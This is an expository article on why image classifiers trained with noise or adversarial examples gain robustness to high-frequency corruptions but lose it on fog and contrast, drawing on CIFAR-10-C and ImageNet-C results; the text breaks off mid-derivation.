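# Conservation of fragility across perturbation types in image models

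## Image corruptions, spatial frequency and the idea of conserved fragility

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Classifiers that do well on clean photographs often fail on the same photographs with added grain, blur or haze. A common remedy is to damage the training images on purpose. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adding random noise to every pixel during training raised a classifier's accuracy under shot noise (the grain that comes from light arriving in discrete packets) from 68% to 92%, but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 90% to 72%.

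They credit the observation to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to make a classifier fail. Ford and colleagues' main argument, however, was that these failures and the failures on random noise are one phenomenon, so progress against adversarial examples should accompany progress on realistic damage of other kinds. Fog and lowered contrast do not fit that expectation.

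The trade-off between corruption types might be a law: any robustness a classifier gains against one type must be lost against another. Or it might be a side effect of a few particular training methods, which a better method would avoid. Control theory has a proved version of such a law, stated in terms of frequency. Frequency is also the best available description of which corruptions a classifier gains or loses robustness against.

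### Images as sums of waves

A grey-scale image is a grid of brightness values. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of striped patterns, each a sine wave that crosses the image at its own angle and spacing. For an image $X$ with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$ is

$$X[m,n]=\frac{1}{d_1 d_2}\sum_{u,v}\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v]\;e^{2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(um/d_1+vn/d_2)}.$$

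Here $\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v]$ is the complex coefficient of the wave with $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from side to side. Its magnitude gives the wave's strength, and its angle, the phase, gives the wave's position. The squared magnitude is the wave's energy. The energies of all the waves add up, apart from a constant factor, to the sum of the squared pixel values, so we can measure what share of the energy in an image, or in a change to an image, lies in a given range of frequencies. A colour image has three grids of these coefficients, one for each channel.

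Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness varies across an image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, each 32 pixels square. In these images, the wave with $u=v=0$ is a uniform grey, the average brightness. A wave with one cycle goes from light to dark and back once across the image, roughly the scale of sky above ground. At sixteen cycles, the finest the grid can hold, neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones. When Yin and colleagues filtered photographs severely, the low-pass versions looked like globs of colour, and the high-pass versions were so faint that the team had to rescale the pixel values to make anything visible.

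Photographs of the world hold most of their energy at low spatial frequencies, so their high-frequency components are faint. In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek took calibrated pictures of woods in New Jersey and found that power fell with spatial frequency $k$ as $1/k^{1.81}$ over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) review many such measurements in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* and put the typical exponent near 2. The exponent varies from picture to picture. *Nature in motion* gives 0.8 to 1.6 for amplitude, which doubles to 1.6 to 3.2 for power.

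Power declines with frequency partly because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness, which favours slow waves. Why the decline follows this particular power law is less settled. Simoncelli and Olshausen list three proposals: the visual world has the same statistics at every scale; sharp edges have a $1/f^2$ power spectrum by themselves; or the sizes and distances of objects follow a distribution that produces this power law.

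A spectrum leaves out phase, which strongly affects how an image looks. Simoncelli and Olshausen generated random noise whose spectrum falls with frequency like that of a natural scene, but the result has no edges or contours. Two changes to an image can therefore have identical spectra and still look very different.

### Where noise, blur, fog and contrast fall

A common corruption is a non-adversarial change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or lowered contrast, applied at a set severity. To find which spatial frequencies a corruption $C$ changes, Yin and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the difference between the corrupted and clean images, $C(X)-X$, and averaged its magnitude over the CIFAR-10 validation images.

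Gaussian noise, an independent normally distributed amount added to each pixel, has the same expected energy at every frequency. It counts as high-frequency only by comparison with photographs, which have less power at high frequencies. If a photograph's power falls as $1/f^2$, its power at sixteen cycles is 1/256 of its power at one cycle. Noise that amounts to 1% of the image's power at one cycle is then about two and a half times the image's power at sixteen, so it barely affects the low frequencies but obscures the high ones.

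Blur also counts as a high-frequency corruption, though it removes real detail rather than adding false detail. Averaging neighbouring pixels leaves low spatial frequencies nearly intact and removes high ones, so a blurred image differs from the clean one mostly in its missing fine detail. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, classify blur as high-frequency because it weakens features such as edges.

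Simulated fog lays a smooth, cloudy pattern over the picture, and most of its energy is at low frequencies. Lowered contrast is a more curious case. It pulls every pixel toward the mean brightness $\bar{X}$ by the same proportion, so that

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)\,(X-\bar{X}),$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of contrast that remains. The change is a faded negative of the photograph itself. It is a low-frequency corruption simply because photographs are mostly low-frequency, although it weakens every wave in the image, fast or slow, by the same factor.

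"High" and "low" are therefore relative terms, and so is the number that Yin and colleagues use to rank corruptions. With $H$ a high-pass filter, the fraction of high-frequency energy is

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

averaged over validation images and severities. On 32-by-32 images their filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 waves, so perfectly even noise would score about 0.71. A different filter would give different values. Saikia and colleagues used a circular one on the larger photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, to order corruptions by the same fraction. Their averaged spectra likewise show noise and blur with relatively more energy at high frequencies than fog, frost, brightness and contrast.

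### CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Most of the measurements come from two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built both by applying corruptions to existing test photographs. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families. Each type is applied at five severities, for a total of 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for small images. Each family also has one extra corruption, which researchers can use to tune a method without using the main test.

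| Family | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise comes from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly toward an object. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity level where they could, so that the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

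Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on their benchmark's corruptions, since a model fitted to the test would look more robust than it is. Training with Gaussian noise comes close to doing that. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results cover speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, but speckle and shot noise are similar to the training noise, so the gains on noise are the less surprising half of the trade-off. Changes in performance on blur or fog, which were absent from training, are better evidence of how training affected the model.

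The test sets also differ slightly. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so each image has some compression damage on top of its named corruption. Yin and colleagues avoided this by corrupting ImageNet photographs in memory, and could implement 12 of the 15 corruptions that way.

The basic result for a model is its accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five severities. To summarise many corruptions in one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{k,s}(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $k$ at severity $s$, and let $f_0$ be a baseline model. With $K$ corruptions,

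$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Yin and colleagues, on CIFAR-10-C, divide by the errors of a naturally trained model, meaning one trained without noise augmentation or adversarial examples. The baseline model scores 1, which most papers write as 100, and lower scores are better. Scores with different baselines are not comparable.

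A calculation with only two corruptions shows how the measure behaves. In Yin and colleagues' results the naturally trained model has an error of 32.3% on shot noise and 10.0% on fog. The model trained with Gaussian noise has 7.7% and 28.1%. Over these two corruptions,

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7.7}{32.3}+\frac{28.1}{10.0}\right)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}(0.24+2.80)=1.52.$$

The noise-trained model is about 50% worse than the baseline by mCE, but its average accuracy on the same two corruptions is higher (82.1% against 78.9%). The two measures rank the models differently because the baseline makes few errors in fog, so an extra percentage point of error in fog raises the mCE about three times as much as one on shot noise. Whether overall robustness has gone up, gone down or stayed constant can therefore depend on how the results for each corruption are combined.

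The mCE also mixes robustness with general accuracy. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100. But it scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, on Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative version, which counts only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images.

### Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to make its average loss small. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how far the network's answer for image $x$ is from the correct label $y$. The naturally trained models in Yin and colleagues' comparisons are trained only on clean photographs with random crops and mirror flips.

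In Gaussian augmentation, Yin and colleagues pick a noise level $\tilde\sigma$ at random between 0 and a maximum $\sigma$ for each batch of training images. They add an independent draw from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,\tilde\sigma^2)$ to every pixel, clip the result to the permitted brightness range of 0 to 1, and then update the parameters as usual. The maximum $\sigma$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. Because $\tilde\sigma$ can be close to zero, the network still trains on some nearly clean images.

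Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for the most harmful change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem. The inner part is a maximum, the worst loss $W$ that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause on a given image:

$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

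The outer part is a minimum over the network's parameters. It applies to the average of $W$ over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

This rewards a network whose loss stays low even after the most harmful change. The search may use only changes in the set $\mathcal{S}$. Without this limit the task would be hopeless, because a change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$, which they set to 8 for CIFAR-10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

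Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right).$$

Each step finds the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value, moves the value a distance $\alpha$ that way, and pulls back ($\Pi$) any value that has gone past the limit. For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues take seven steps of size 2 and then update the parameters on the altered images. To check the method, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that one run raises the loss about as much as any search of this kind can, though a rare and much worse change could still exist within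 the limit.

The limit restricts the size of a perturbation but not its spatial frequency. It allows both a faint haze and a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel, as long as neither changes any pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. Fog dense enough to hide an object far exceeds the limit.

### Conservation of fragility

"Conservation of fragility" is a term from control theory, the study of systems that measure their own output and correct it, such as thermostats and autopilots. It refers to a trade-off that no redesign of the controller can remove, in which a system that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. A theorem called the Bode sensitivity integral fixes the total across frequencies under stated conditions. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* calls the same idea "conservation of robustness". The theorem's frequencies are rates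 of change over time in a feedback loop, whereas those in an image are cycles across space. To apply the term to image classifiers, someone would have to name the quantity that stays constant and show that no change in training can alter its total.

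## What noise training and adversarial training gain and lose

In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both did much worse than natural training on fog and contrast. They were testing whether robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to random noise improve together, and most of their results fitted their argument that they do. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared a naturally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the adversarially trained model released by Mądry and colleagues, and their own models trained with Gaussian augmentation. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 76.3% with natural training to 80.9% with adversarial training and 81.2% with Gaussian augmentation at a maximum noise level $\sigma$ of 0.1.

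For this effect, Yin and colleagues quote a fall in accuracy on contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. This is Ford and colleagues' result for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the most severe of five contrast levels. Averaged over all five levels, accuracy falls less, from 92.2% to 77.0%. At the mildest level, the adversarially trained model scores 86.7%, about the same as on clean images. Gaussian augmentation does even worse than adversarial training at the most severe level, scoring 19.4%, while guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. In the most severe fog, the naturally trained model scores 76.6%, the adversarially trained one 44.2% and the noise-trained one 38.0%.

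Training with more noise did not make the model more robust to noise. When Ford and colleagues raised the maximum $\sigma$ of the training noise from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 84.6% on shot noise and from 58.9% to 41.5% on contrast. Average accuracy over the benchmark dropped to 74.7%, below that of the naturally trained model.

### Accuracy on each corruption

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Wide ResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep with unusually wide layers. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in percent and averaged over the five severities, were:

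| Corruption | Natural | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
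| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Gaussian augmentation improved accuracy on nine of the 15 corruptions, and adversarial training improved it on eight. The gains were largest on noise, glass blur and pixelation, but both methods slightly reduced accuracy on defocus and motion blur.

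Part of each loss comes from lower general accuracy. The adversarially trained model is nine percentage points less accurate than the naturally trained one on clean images, which is more than enough to explain its eight-point loss on brightness. It loses 17 points in fog, so about half of that loss is specific to fog. The noise-trained model loses less than three points on clean images but 18 in fog and 25 on contrast, so Gaussian augmentation shows the trade-off more clearly.

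The evidence that adversarial training hurts accuracy on the contrast corruption is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which naturally trained model serves as the baseline. Yin and colleagues' accuracies for the adversarially trained model match those of Ford and colleagues to within a tenth of a point on every corruption, so the two teams almost certainly tested the same network. Their naturally trained networks have the same design, but Ford and colleagues' scores 92.2% on contrast and Yin and colleagues' scores 82.3%. Adversarial training therefore lowers contrast accuracy by 15 points in the first paper and by five in the second, and five points is less than the loss on clean images. Yin and colleagues' naturally trained model drops 14 points from clean to low-contrast images, compared with ten for the adversarially trained one.

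For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with Gaussian noise augmentation. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise, from 42.9% to 68.2% on shot noise and from 41.9% to 52.2% on frosted glass blur. It fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast changes. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.2% to about 74.3%. Average accuracy over the 12 corruptions they could apply rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet model for comparison.

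### How to make a Fourier heat map

Fog and noise differ in spatial frequency, but fog is also a larger change and covers the image unevenly. A Fourier heat map removes the last two differences by testing a classifier on images with one wave added at a time, always at the same strength.

Yin and colleagues start with a basis wave $U_{i,j}$, a striped pattern containing a single spatial frequency. Its Fourier transform has at most two nonzero coefficients, one at position $(i,j)$ and one at the mirror position on the other side of the centre, because a wave made of real brightness values always has such a pair. They scale the pattern so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) is 1. Then they add it to a test image $X$:

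$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $v$ is the chosen norm of the perturbation, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, drawn separately for each colour channel. A negative $r$ swaps the wave's light and dark stripes. The colour of the cell at $(i,j)$ shows the classifier's error rate over many images altered in this way. Repeating the measurement for every wave fills in the map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

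For CIFAR-10 they set $v=4$ and averaged over 1,000 test images. A norm of 4 spread over the 1,024 pixels of one channel changes a typical pixel by $4/32=0.125$, an eighth of the brightness range. That is about four times the largest change that Mądry and colleagues allowed in adversarial training, so the stripes are plainly visible. For ImageNet they set $v=15.7$, which changes a typical pixel in a 224-by-224 image by about 0.07. They used the whole validation set and plotted only the 63-by-63 block of lowest frequencies.

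The naturally trained CIFAR-10 model makes many errors everywhere except in a small region at the centre of the map. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduce errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrink the low-error region at the centre. Yin and colleagues call this loss "subtle but distinct". The ImageNet maps show the same change for Gaussian augmentation. Some single waves at this strength cut ImageNet accuracy below 30%.

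Both kinds of training reduce errors over most of the map and increase them in only a few cells, so an unweighted sum of errors over the map would fall. The losses still matter because photographs, fog and lowered contrast all have most of their energy in those few cells. The map also depends on the choice to give every wave the same norm. A wave of norm 4 is small relative to a photograph's low-frequency content but large relative to its high-frequency content, which is probably part of why the naturally trained model is robust only at the centre.

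*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies the method to CIFAR-10 networks with most of their connections removed, and reports separate averages for low frequencies ($|i|+|j|\le 8$) and high ones. The low band contains 145 of the 1,024 cells, so averaging over it could easily hide a loss confined to the cells nearest the centre, like the one Yin and colleagues found.

### Noise confined to a band of frequencies

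Real disturbances combine many waves, so Yin and colleagues also tested noise limited to a band of frequencies. For each channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, they drew Gaussian noise, passed it through a low-pass or high-pass filter of varying width, and rescaled the result to a norm of 8. Without rescaling, a narrow filter would leave a much weaker perturbation because it removes most of the noise.

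A low-frequency bandwidth of 3 keeps only nine coefficients, which are the uniform shift and waves of at most one cycle in each direction. The noise looks like broad, smooth shading or a colour cast, with a typical change of a quarter of the brightness range. Under this noise, the naturally trained model had less than half the error rate of either augmented model. Under high-frequency noise, both augmented models did far better than the naturally trained one.

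This result shows that purely additive low-frequency noise also favours the naturally trained model, which rules out the explanation that the fog and contrast losses come from some peculiarity of those two corruptions. The ratio of errors is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the naturally trained model already does better on clean images, with an error of 3.7% against 6.3% for the model trained with Gaussian noise and 12.8% for the adversarially trained one. A ratio below one half is therefore a larger advantage over the noise-trained model than on clean images, but not over the adversarially trained model.

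Other experiments in the same paper, which put filters in front of the classifier, give evidence about the mechanism. Two more experiments complicate this account. Training on noise with the spectrum of fog lowered accuracy on foggy images, and AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on nearly all corruptions at once.

### Adversarial training on full ImageNet

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, filled the gap that Ford and Yin had left by testing adversarially trained models on ImageNet-C. They took two networks that other groups had trained to resist adversarial examples and compared them with ordinary networks of the same size. Selected accuracies, in percent, were:

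| Corruption | ResNet-50, natural | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, natural | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

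The losses on fog and contrast are very large, and neither network made the usual offsetting gain on Gaussian noise, where the ResNet-50 lost nine points. The clearest gain that both networks share is on pixelation, but they are worse on most of the benchmark.

Two features of the comparison exaggerate the harm to average accuracy on corrupted images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies only 60.5% of clean images correctly, about 15 points below the ordinary one, so a ten-point fall on corrupted images is expected. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also has an extra denoising layer, so it differs from the model it is compared with in more than training. Neither comes close to explaining the fall in accuracy on foggy images from 49.1% to 4.6%.

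Universal adversarial training, a related method, uses perturbations that each fool a network on many images. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, it raised AlexNet's average accuracy slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%, but accuracy in fog again fell sharply, from 18.1% to 4.3%. Accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 14.7% to 4.8%.

### The size of the training perturbation

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raises average accuracy on corrupted images, while Rusak and colleagues found that it lowers it. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) traced much of the disagreement to the size of the perturbations used in training. Earlier studies of corruption had used public models unchanged. The developers of those models had chosen a perturbation size to resist adversarial attacks, which is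 not necessarily the right size for resisting fog or noise.

Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of many sizes. In one set of runs they limited the change to each pixel value, as Mądry and colleagues did. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 82.7% with a limit of 1 brightness level and 73.8% with the customary limit of 8, compared with 74.5% without adversarial training. They attribute the drop to larger perturbations reducing accuracy on clean images, which lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. However, Ford and colleagues' model, which used a larger network and different training settings, still beat its baseline with a limit of 8, so perturbation size isn't the only factor.

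Kireev and colleagues also tried limiting the norm of the whole perturbation, known as the $\ell_2$ norm, in place of the change to each value, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted norm over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the accuracies are again in percent:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
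| 0 (natural) | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.05 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 81.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 85.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 82.9 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

This is the best evidence that adversarial training itself causes the losses. They grow steadily with the radius and are already present at 0.01, where the typical change to a pixel value is about a twentieth of one brightness level. Lower general accuracy cannot explain them, because at a radius of 0.1 the model has lost 1.5 points on clean images but 11 in fog and 13 on contrast.

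The trade-off between noise and fog also varies greatly with the radius. As the radius increases to 0.1, accuracy on Gaussian noise rises by 36 points while accuracy on fog falls by 11. Beyond 0.2, accuracy falls on noise, fog and contrast, so reducing the radius from 1 could improve all three.

Training on perturbations within a radius of 0.1 changes how a network responds to much larger ones. Kireev and colleagues found that fog in CIFAR-10-C changes an image by an average norm of 2.8 at its mildest and 10.2 at its most severe, which is 28 to 100 times the training radius.

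The choice of norm matters less than the size of the perturbation. With the best size for each, the $\ell_2$ limit gives 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and the $\ell_\infty$ limit gives 82.7%. The dataset matters more. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, tuning raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7% with the $\ell_\infty$ limit and to 48.4% with the $\ell_2$ limit. Kireev and colleagues used the subset because searching over sizes on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute. Rusak and colleagues' models would probably have lost much less accuracy with a smaller perturbation, but the ImageNet-100 results give little reason to expect a large gain.

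Choosing the radius by its score on the test corruptions could make the method look better than it is. Kireev and colleagues checked this by choosing the radius again with the benchmark's four extra corruptions. They got the same radius in every case but one, where the test accuracy did not change.

They also compared several related methods on CIFAR-10-C, and all of them lost accuracy on fog and contrast. Gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for having a loss that changes quickly with its input, lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1% on fog and from 76.4% to 68.1% on contrast. AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that keeps separate internal normalisation for clean and altered images and uses only the clean version at test time, lost the least accuracy. It dropped only slightly on fog, to 88.2%, but fell to 68.6% on contrast, while its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from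 47.1% to 77.0%.

### Clean training images and compressed test images

The drawbacks of Gaussian augmentation also depend on the training setup. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images at one fixed noise level overfits to that level, with higher loss at both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of each batch clean mostly fixed this and raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

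Including clean images in training reduced the accuracy lost on fog and contrast but did not eliminate the loss. A network trained with noise on every image scored 71.5% on fog and 58.4% on contrast. A second network, trained with half the images clean, scored 78.7% and 66.3%, still about ten points below natural training on each. The second network trained at twice the noise level of the first, so weaker noise does not explain the improvement. Ford's and Yin's recipe, which draws the noise level at random, lies between these two.

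On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues reported almost no loss in accuracy. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs and trained it further with noise at $\sigma=0.5$ added to half of each batch. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on Gaussian noise, fell from 46% to 44% on fog, and stayed at 39% on contrast.

The clean half of the batch could explain this result, but so could the test images. Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed. Ford and colleagues had tested one pair of ImageNet networks, one trained with noise and one without, on both the published files and corruptions applied in memory. In memory, noise training lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the published files, the two networks scored 52.4% and 52.3% in fog, and the loss on contrast also disappeared.

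Compression seems to mask the loss in fog by hurting the naturally trained network more. It lowered that network's accuracy in fog by over seven points and the noise-trained network's by less than two. Noise training does help with compression, and Ford and colleagues' network improved from 56.2% to 63.6% on the benchmark's own JPEG corruption. A fog test on the compressed files therefore measures fog and fine-grained damage together, and the gain on fine-grained damage can cancel the loss on fog. Any such gain is too small to offset the loss for the adversarially trained ImageNet models, whose accuracy in fog fell to about 5% on the same files.

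### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work found the same trade-off in a network trained without noise or adversarial examples. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a network with push-pull layers, which imitate inhibition in biological vision, on CIFAR-10-C. Its average accuracy on the four noise corruptions was 65.5%, against 51.5% for a standard ResNet-18, but it was less accurate on fog (64.9% against 70.8%) and contrast (49.7% against 53.8%). Its accuracy on clean images was also two points lower, which accounts for part of these losses. The ResNet-18 reached only 84.8% on clean images, which is weak for CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better networks.

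One proposed method trains the early layers to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it. This raised accuracy on blurred images by about two points, but lowered accuracy on both noisy and foggy images by about two points each.

Fog can also severely reduce the accuracy of naturally trained models if the task makes them rely on low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) covers tasks in which surface texture identifies the category. Fog cut accuracy on these by as much as 70%, and removing low-frequency components from the images improved it by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy in fog stayed close to clean accuracy. The good performance of naturally trained models in fog, which is the baseline for all the comparisons above, therefore depends partly on the use of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

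In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that noise training need not reduce accuracy on fog. They used DINOv2, a method that trains a network on unlabelled images, and added noise to only one randomly placed square patch of each image. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's output and tested it on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on Gaussian noise, from 38.4% to 40.2% on fog, and from 45.8% to 47.8% on contrast. It fell by one or two points each on defocus blur, Gaussian blur and snow.

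Since their test set derives from ImageNet-C, compression may be masking a loss here, as it did for Ford and colleagues. But the noise-trained network was also slightly more accurate on clean images (74.1% against 73.5%), and the results show no sign of the ten-point losses that Yin and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues also produced a mild version of the reverse trade-off. They trained a network on shrunken images, which lack fine detail, for the first three-quarters of its training and on full-size images for the rest. Compared with a network trained on full-size images throughout, it was better on contrast (55.2% against 51.5%) and fog (48.2% against 47.1%), but worse on Gaussian noise (29.6% against 32.1%). Their clean accuracy was nearly the same (78.4% against 78.6%).

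## How noise training shifts a model toward low frequencies

Photographs carry information about their category at both low and high spatial frequencies, and an ordinary network learns to use both. The high-frequency part is faint, so noise in the training images hides it first. A network trained on such images relies less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and colour. Fog and lowered contrast alter those patterns, so they cause more errors in this network than in an ordinary one. Yin and colleagues proposed this explanation for the trade-off between corruption types, and a classifier with only two inputs can show how it could work.

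### Information about the category in each band

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered photographs to find out how much a network can learn from either end of the frequency spectrum. Networks given only the low frequencies still classified more than 30% of images correctly, and those given only the faint high frequencies reached about 50%.

Unlike those networks, an ordinary network can use both low and high frequencies. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) examines which it uses, with a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequency components. A network trained on these images lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original test images, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored just 27.5% on the filtered ones.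 The ordinary network depended on fine detail, even though a network can classify the images almost as well without it.

High frequencies matter more for some datasets than for others. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, randomly deleted frequency components during training and then tested the models on intact images. Deleting 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made little difference on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

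Low frequencies also withstand corruption better than high frequencies. The doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) compared the energy of images with that of several corruptions and adversarial attacks at each frequency. The ratio of image energy to perturbation energy fell roughly as a power law as frequency increased, which for white noise follows from its flat spectrum.

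Luo also trained networks on one band at a time, filling the other band with content from a randomly chosen image. Both networks reached high accuracy on their training images, but the high-frequency one did poorly on new images. Luo's test is harsher than the one that gave Yin's higher figure of 50%, because the high-frequency network has to ignore strong low-frequency content from the wrong picture.

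### Noise and the weights of a linear classifier

Suppose there are two equally common categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is summarised by one number per frequency band. In band $b$ the number $x_b$ is normally distributed around $y\,m_b$ with variance $v_b$, independently of the other bands. Here $m_b$ is the class mean, and $v_b$ is the within-class variance, which measures how much images of the same category differ. The evidence for $+1$ over $-1$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

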